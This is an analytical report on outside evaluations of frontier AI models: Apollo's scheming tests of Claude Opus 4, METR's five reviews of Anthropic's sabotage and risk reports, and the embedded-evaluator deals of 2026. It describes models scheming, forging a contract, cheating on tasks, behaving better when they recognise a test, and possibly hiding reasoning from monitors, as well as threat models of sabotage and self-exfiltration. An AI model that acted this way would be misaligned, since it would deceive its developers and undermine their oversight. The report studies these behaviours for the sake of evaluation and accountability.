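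While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained the model without the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data, but also had to make several other changes to training to fix the problem. In one of Anthropic's tests, the system prompt asked the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots nearly always complied, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

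Anthropic also criticised the tests. Most of Apollo's system prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none resembled the ordinary instructions for a helpful assistant. Toy details, such as obviously invented company names, made the real level of risk hard to judge. Apollo acknowledged a related weakness. If one model schemes in 70% of strongly nudged runs and another in 30%, the results don't show whether the first is better at scheming or just more willing to do it.

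### The version that shipped

At launch, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It inferred from its own audits of similar scenarios that the final model behaved roughly like other released models. It also claimed more broadly that the model was, overall, about as prone to misaligned actions as its predecessors.

Apollo then tested the released model and published the results about four weeks after the launch. Without a nudge, the released model schemed roughly half as often as the snapshot, with the rate falling on five tasks and rising on one. With a strong nudge, the rate fell on four tasks and rose on three, with no significant change overall. The released model still schemed more without a nudge than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models.

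Anthropic was therefore right that the model had improved, but too generous in calling Opus 4 comparable to earlier models on these tests. However, Apollo found that more capable models from every developer schemed more on average, so Opus 4 may not have been unusual for a model of its ability. The system card's changelog lists two later updates, and neither mentions the retest.

The retest also raises a question about Anthropic's diagnosis. If excessive deference to system prompts caused most of the scheming, fixing it should have helped most when the system prompt was most strongly worded, but the rate barely fell in those cases. One possible reason is that Anthropic trained the model to resist plainly harmful instructions, while Apollo's strongly worded goals could be harmless, such as promoting renewable energy. The diagnosis may be correct for the faults Anthropic saw in its own tests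 but not fully explain the scheming Apollo saw.

### Whether the advice changed anything

Developers don't normally release early snapshots, and Anthropic already knew about this one's main fault and would probably have fixed it without Apollo. But the snapshot may not have been very early. The forged contract in Apollo's most extreme transcript is dated 29 April 2025. Apollo gave its scenarios believable dates, so it probably ran that test around then, about three weeks before the launch.

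Anthropic (2025) wrote in its pilot risk report that early alignment tests influenced training "at a high level", for instance in how much harmlessness training the model received and how much that training emphasised system prompts. Anthropic did not separate Apollo's contribution from that of its own testers. It said that Apollo had never shared the full details of its tests, which kept Anthropic from training the model to pass them but also meant that only Apollo could repeat them on the final version.

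Dated internal records could settle most of this by showing when Anthropic's staff first reported the deference problem, when Apollo's advice arrived, and which changes to training came after it. An independent reviewer would also want to know whether anyone had proposed releasing the snapshot or was already using it at work. Apollo's advice covered internal use, but Anthropic did not say in its reply whether staff had been using the snapshot or had stopped.

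The case belongs at the third level of the outcome scale because Anthropic changed the model to fix a fault that Apollo had reported. Apollo shares the credit with Anthropic's own testers and may deserve only a small part of it. The case would reach the fourth level only if records showed that Anthropic had planned to release or use the snapshot and dropped the plan because of Apollo's advice.

### How Apollo measured up

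Apollo did reasonably well on independence. Anthropic was paying for the work, yet Apollo gave it very unwelcome advice. Anthropic published that advice and brought Apollo back to test later models. Outsiders learned of the advice quickly through news stories such as Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). But Apollo published its detailed results on the snapshot with Anthropic's permission, and a developer that can refuse permission has some control over how much of a criticism the public can check.

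Apollo's access was weaker. It could run the snapshot and read the transcripts, but it did not know how Anthropic had trained the model, or what safeguards Anthropic had added or planned to add before release. Apollo later cited these gaps among its reasons for being unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It was competent enough to find a serious fault, but it did not have a better set of tests ready in time, and it struggled to say what scheming in toy scenarios implied for real use.

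Apollo had no formal influence over the release. The process Anthropic described required tests for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous abilities. The alignment assessment was a first-time pilot, and no rule obliged Anthropic to answer Apollo before the launch.

Apollo's advice might have been more useful if it had been worded differently. Apollo later called it a "soft recommendation" against deploying the snapshot before further investigation and safety training, and regretted that some readers had misunderstood it. It drafted a better version, which warned that everyday users would probably encounter some deception and asked Anthropic to find out where the scheming came from, especially when the model schemed without being nudged. An outsider can check whether a developer has met a request like that, whereas advice that only opposes deployment stops applying as soon as the developer produces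 a new snapshot.

### Later Claude models

In June 2025, Apollo found that models recognised a test and acted on that recognition in less than 1% of cases, but the problem grew quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its "most aligned" model yet when it released the model that autumn. Apollo measured low rates of deception in Sonnet 4.5, but said it could not rule out that this was partly because the model was aware of being tested.

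According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. But the company accepted that the influence on behaviour was a problem, because a model that needs such reminders may behave worse without them.

Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic had released the model by 6 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a statement, which Apollo co-wrote, explaining why. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo therefore expected to learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a significant amount of time. It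 said its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of the same model for three working days and reported finding no sabotage of safety research. It warned that it had used few scenarios and that the model might behave differently outside a test. In the institute's scenarios, the model seldom remarked that it was being tested, so the frequency of such remarks seems to depend heavily on the test's design.

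Anthropic reported that the institute's findings largely matched its own and that Apollo's work was inconclusive, and it released the model. Apollo's refusal belongs at the bottom of the outcome scale, although Apollo had made no criticism for Anthropic to answer.

By autumn 2026, Apollo was also testing OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers Apollo's alignment evaluation in less than a page. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

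### When a test stops giving evidence

Apollo was right to say plainly that it had learned little about Opus 4.6. If it had reported only that it found no egregious misalignment, many readers would have taken that as a pass. The institute's approach is also defensible, because readers learn more from a narrow result with stated limits than from no result. Which approach is better depends on whether the evaluator believes a misaligned model would have produced a different result, which Apollo evidently did not.

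To make its tests more convincing, UK AISI improved the simulated software environment around them until models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run inside it from real use. But models could still identify the alignment tests when asked, because the tasks themselves were suspicious. For example, an easy chance to sabotage safety research looks suspicious even in a realistic environment.

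Evaluators can also measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) ran a task in which models tended to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice called it very tentative. But finding such a gap shows an evaluator that the model's good behaviour in that test depends partly on thinking it is being watched.

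Apollo's own answer is to look beyond tests. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control:

- Training did not reward it.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
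- Monitors would notice the model reasoning about it.

Evaluation awareness weakens the second claim most. Training records and logs of real work can provide evidence for the first and third claims even if the model recognizes every test as a test, but an evaluator can get those records and logs only from the developer.

### Whether a release should wait

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process was breaking down. There is a good case against requiring a conclusive outside test before every release. Nobody knows how long it would take to design one, and later models might also recognize that they were being tested. Under such a requirement, an evaluator could block a release indefinitely just by failing to find a method that works. Anthropic also had other evidence about Opus 4.6, including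 its own audits and reports from staff who had used the model.

The other risk is that a model gets less scrutiny because it is better at spotting tests. If an inconclusive result never delays the launch, the developer has little reason to give evaluators more time or better access. Apollo had less than two weeks with Opus 4.6 because of Anthropic's schedule.

How long to wait should depend on how much harm the model could do if it were misaligned. In May 2025, Apollo itself thought the early Opus 4 was too weak to cause a catastrophe, so uncertainty about its aims was easier to tolerate. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark thresholds below which Anthropic could easily rule out the next level of risk from automated AI research. Anthropic still ruled that level out, but mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of its employees. Because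 this left little margin for safety, evidence about the model's alignment mattered more, and there was a decent case for giving Apollo a few more weeks.

A fixed extension would avoid giving the evaluator an open-ended veto. If the evaluator still had no answer when the extension ended, the developer could release the model, but it should first state in writing what other evidence fills the gap and lower its stated confidence if nothing does. Delaying the public launch would not stop use inside the company, which often begins long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, so an evaluator that first sees a model two weeks before launch may already be too late.

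## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the longest public series of outside challenges to a developer's written risk claims. METR mainly checked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, whereas Apollo had tested a model. METR agreed every time that the risk was low, but sometimes thought Anthropic had not shown it. Anthropic corrected its text in response to some of the reviews, but there is no public evidence that any of them changed a release.

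### The pilot report of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of their successors or copying themselves out of the company's control. The argument rested on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

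Anthropic published two reviews with the report, an internal one that Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote for its Alignment Stress-Testing team and an external one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work, starting on 20 August. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from the alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous levels of autonomy. It also had permission to ask Apollo about the early version of Opus 4.

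METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. A model penalised for revealing a scheme in its reasoning may learn to leave it out, which would make its reasoning traces misleading. Anthropic first answered that such pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

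That is probably the most useful result of any of the five reviews. METR asked a precise question whose answer Anthropic had not checked carefully enough, though METR did not find the fact itself or catch Anthropic in a lie. METR also wanted to look for inconsistencies by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it completed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial contradictions, but one interview is a weak check on a company's account of itself.

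METR still disagreed with Anthropic mainly about what it called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would have to work out its deception in writing, where people could see it. METR replied that simple deception might need no written plan, because training could make it a habit. METR also found the auditing games weak evidence, because the planted behaviours were so broad and easy to trigger that finding them showed little about whether Anthropic would catch something rare or subtle.

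An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of which were new. METR agreed that the sabotage risk was very low.

### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 review

On 11 February 2026, soon after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a draft sabotage risk report for the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on the unredacted text, a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major objections to Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

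One of METR's concerns was that Anthropic's alignment tests might miss misbehaviour. The model could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected its behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and different ways of detecting cheating for the two models.

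METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability. METR wanted Anthropic to predict which long tasks the model would fail, so that someone could test the prediction.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR then wrote a second review and published both reviews on 12 March. In the second, METR kept both of its major objections but moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on one of Anthropic's four main claims, that its training practices were unlikely to produce dangerous goals. METR remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from Anthropic's assessment.

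Between the two versions, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already settled. One of the nine was that Anthropic treated reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model earns rewards for success, as nearly the only possible source of misalignment. Anthropic could address all nine by explaining its reasoning better or adding information it already had. To address the objections about test awareness and the model's abilities, it would have needed new experiments, and six days was too short to run them.

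Anthropic also did not make some easy fixes. Its conclusion in the pilot report depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The Opus 4.6 report omitted this condition. In its first review, METR asked Anthropic to restore it, and METR repeated the request in its second.

Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to try. In private correspondence, Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

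### A survey that could not show low risk

In its broader risk report of February 2026, Anthropic also assessed automated research, the danger that a model could take over research in AI or another field. It concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe this way was very low. This claim concerns ability more than aims, but the two are connected because Anthropic had used the same employee survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not carry out complex sabotage.

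The survey asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" could not have shown that the chance was very low.

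Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Three thought such a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five had never directly answered the question, though Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question.

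METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists further problems. Anthropic told staff in the survey itself that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and one heading was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up only with people who gave alarming answers can only make the overall result less alarming. METR also doubted, based on its own trials, that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

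Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research also had a gap, because a model could speed up AI progress dramatically without doing that. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science in months of public use. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

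On 8 May, METR again published an original and an updated review. For the updated review, it assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey count, and so removed one significant and one minor issue. It judged the evidence inadequate in both versions. METR wisely recommended that people read the original, since the updated version mentions Anthropic's miscount only in a footnote and the appendix.

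### The chain of claims in the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covered the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and one it called Model 2. The misalignment section of the *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, given here in plainer words.

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to do harm unnoticed.
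2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that pervades the model's behaviour is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that appears only in certain situations should cause little harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from the kind that appears only in certain situations.
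6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from missed, pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The worst case is a model with pervasive bad aims that nobody has noticed, and Anthropic's answer to it depends mostly on claim 3. Suppose, for illustration, that "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means 60%. Safeguards would then fail 40% of the time, so they would reduce the risk by a factor of only 2.5. For the overall chance of a catastrophe to stay below one in 1,000, the chance that such a model exists and tries to cause one would have to be below one in 400.

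**Missed, pervasive misalignment (claim 3).** Anthropic offered four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, an examination of how it had trained the current models, and the results of its alignment assessment. It judged that each made hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they made it "very unlikely".

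That step assumes the four lines of evidence are fairly independent. Suppose someone starts at even odds that the model is aligned, and each line is four times as likely to look good for an aligned model as for a misaligned one. Four independent lines would raise the odds to 256 to 1, leaving a 0.4% chance of hidden misalignment. But three of the lines depend on Anthropic being able to notice misalignment. Earlier models, for example, may look safe only because nobody found their faults. If those three lines count as one, the odds fall to 16 to 1 and the chance of hidden misalignment rises to about 6%.

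A confirmed case of a model persistently and covertly working against Anthropic across ordinary tasks would refute claim 3. If Anthropic's auditors missed a planted aim of similar subtlety, or if a model behaved much worse once researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, the claim could still be true, but the alignment assessment would be weaker evidence for it.

METR's objections to a similar claim about Opus 4.6 show how claim 1, on covert capabilities, could be wrong. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 gained little from hidden reasoning in mathematics, and expected the same in other fields because mathematics should benefit from such reasoning more than most. METR disagreed, arguing that deciding whether to cheat takes much less thought than a hard proof, and that a model gains more from hiding that decision.

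This kind of evidence also assumes that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Researchers could check this by training a copy of the model to conceal sabotage and measuring how often it succeeds. If it often succeeds, the claim is wrong. METR already had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring with their written reasoning turned off.

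**The list of dangers (claim 7).** Anthropic identified specific pathways to a catastrophe and assessed the risk from each. This works only if any pathway it left out is unlikely or resembles one on the list. A critic can refute the claim without access to the model, by describing a credible pathway that Anthropic's safeguards do not cover. Barrett and colleagues tried this against Google DeepMind's argument, and METR raised the same kind of objection with its point about other developers using Claude.

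Anthropic also included Claude's review of the misalignment section. A model can find gaps in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence that the model can be trusted.

### Why "very low" became "low"

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this was one of two ratings out of four that went up. The other, for known types of chemical and biological weapons, rose after Anthropic discovered that a filter had had a gap for eleven months.

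No comparable discovery explains the change for misalignment. Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the new rating looks more like a wider margin for error. The limitations Anthropic listed suggest where it felt least sure. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believed, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and some situation-dependent faults might be more harmful and harder to find than it expected. The models had also changed, and the February report did not apply to the more capable Mythos line.

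METR had complained about two of those weaknesses, test awareness and hidden abilities, since 2025. Anthropic's wording also moved towards METR's position. Anthropic had said Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its assessment, which METR doubted. It now called strong covert capabilities "unlikely". The two claims differ, though, and more capable models would justify weaker wording even without criticism.

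METR never asked for a higher rating. It had endorsed "very low" in both of its earlier sabotage reviews, and its review of the August misalignment section came out more than two months after the new rating. Its earlier criticism may have made Anthropic more cautious, but nothing public shows that it did.

### The reviews of October and November 2026

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. A reader of the report can check whether its eight claims support its conclusion. But the most useful correction to the pilot report came from questions about what was missing from the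 text, and METR had less opportunity to ask such questions in this review.

METR had much better access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the company defined as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI assistance.

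Anthropic had said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, August 2026). In the private version, Anthropic was less certain, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low.

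Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. That is 1.5% below the threshold of two, a gap far too small to measure reliably. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate, but it omitted the doubt about whether the company had crossed its own threshold. Outsiders learned of that doubt because METR had seen the private report.

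Anthropic had also moved closer to the measure METR wanted. In May, METR had objected that ruling out full automation did not rule out a dangerous acceleration. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research before the August report, making the speed of progress central. METR's criticism may have contributed, but Anthropic also needed a new measure because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

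### Anthropic's control over what METR published

METR could see confidential material only by giving Anthropic some power over its text. The terms varied.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | Effect on the published review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, answers from staff | Check before publication, understood as protecting secrets | None |
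| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Unpublished supplement, including survey questions | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal report only | Redaction of any part and a general veto | No redactions; minor edits after feedback |
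| Automated research, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Redaction of non-public information | METR described any redactions important to its conclusions |

An unused veto can still affect a review, because the evaluator may soften the text to get it published. The May review is good evidence against serious softening, since METR published a very unwelcome verdict that Anthropic could have blocked. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. Even so, an evaluator should not have to depend on the good behaviour of the company it criticises, and METR said in both March and May that it wanted to end general vetoes.

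Limiting the company to redaction solves only part of the problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate assessment published the same day as the November review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator with more access sees more confidential information, so readers may be able to check less of its reasoning.

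Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would generally have to step aside.

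The criticism about authority is clearly right, but the one about closeness is harder to settle. METR said that Anthropic had miscounted a survey and failed to support a conclusion, which a captured reviewer usually wouldn't do. Social ties might have more influence on the overall verdict, which depends most on judgement, and METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict all five times. But the models probably did pose a low risk, and if so, an evaluator with no ties would also have agreed.

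### Only the text changed

None of the five reviews could have stopped the release of the models it covered. The pilot review appeared about five months after Opus 4 launched. The two reviews concerning Opus 4.6 appeared about five weeks and three months after its release. By the time of the later one, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the February report did not apply. The October and November reviews came 14 and 16 weeks after the August report's cut-off date.

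The first three belong at the second level of the outcome scale, because Anthropic reworded its claims or, in the May case, METR expected it to. The pilot review may belong slightly higher. METR had advised Anthropic to avoid putting unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, and said that the company had suggested steps in that direction for future models. There is no documented response to the October and November reviews, though METR may have influenced the training delay that Anthropic announced 25 days after the November review.

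Changes to the reports' text still have some value. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but came to credit Anthropic with disclosing a lot of information that it did not have to, including some that was alarming. Officials and rival developers may rely on what Anthropic writes, and a company that expects someone to check its survey has a reason to design the next one better.

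The reviews were late, and METR used the release itself as evidence. In March, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The lack of a major incident is decent evidence about ability, since people would probably notice if a model began automating a field of science. It is weaker evidence about hidden aims, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would also cause no major incident in those weeks.

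METR might have reached a different verdict before the release. It could have run its own tests by then, but it could not have observed months of public use, and it said in May that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it. Even with a different verdict, Anthropic could have gone ahead with the release. In February, Anthropic had said that if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, it would need to write more comprehensive risk reports. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

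## Evaluators embedded in AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports only after the models were in use, and its reviews mostly dealt with what the company had written down. An embedded evaluator can start earlier and look for what the company left out. But the company still chooses the evaluators, and none of them appears to have the power to delay a release.

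### Why evaluators want to work inside

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that a test of the finished model comes too late and covers too little. Apollo Research argued in September that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on facts about the company that an evaluator can't learn by questioning the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model and how the company responds to an alert.

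METR gave another reason in June, after evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model often cheated on its tests, and OpenAI shared incidents of misbehaviour from its own monitoring. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since a company that notices fairly open misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. A later model with a much cleaner record could worry METR more, because it might have learned to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop. A model that had stopped misbehaving and one that hid it would both do well on a test before release. METR said that telling them apart takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

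### What the two companies agreed to

In an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". The companies made a looser promise under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although Anthropic said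 in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably big enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees. But it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to avoid findings that would deter customers.

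The October update also announced that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six evaluators have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked.

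On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. The table compares four of the agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
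| What evaluators may see | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Access comparable to an employee's, by Anthropic's description | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models with full reasoning traces; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Who chooses the questions | Unclear | Unclear; many details still open in September | Apollo's four claims about subversion, but the two sides dispute the scope | Agreed in advance: how well OpenAI's alignment tests work |
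| Who pays | METR, though Anthropic supplies free computing credits | Anthropic | Unclear; Apollo generally charges clients | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Time | Since October 2026 | Investment planned over five years | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Control over publication | Anthropic may redact but not veto | No settled rules in September | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
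| Power to delay a release | None known | None known | None known | None in the published terms |

Under one of the other two OpenAI agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It has also tested how well OpenAI's internal monitoring works, and the two have preliminarily agreed to repeat the test.

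Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. That seems right, because Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's researchers rather than dispute their claims, though the work may well make models safer.

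### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Critics quickly pointed out that OpenAI's pilot gave evaluators much less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

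Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had asked for something like this. Korbak and colleagues wanted well-defined procedures for working with outsiders, and people on an approved list at least know that they are safe to talk. The list does little to help an employee who has noticed a problem but isn't on it, because they cannot discuss the problem properly with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

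Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or a formal statement from OpenAI before reporting it. The rule is sensible because the engineer may be wrong or have outdated information. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but not what the engineer said.

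By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

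OpenAI's announcement gives Apollo's complaint some support. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the company said Apollo would draw on evidence from training, safety testing and internal use, and promised access to models, in the plural, even for the first stage. But it also said "selected" models, so the extent of the promised access is open to dispute. If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo can't properly test OpenAI's claims about internal use or monitoring.

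OpenAI says in its defence that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A small pilot is a reasonable way to start, and OpenAI chose credible evaluators. But the pilot is not what Altman promised, and Transluce wrote before its work began that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

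### The Frontier Risk Report

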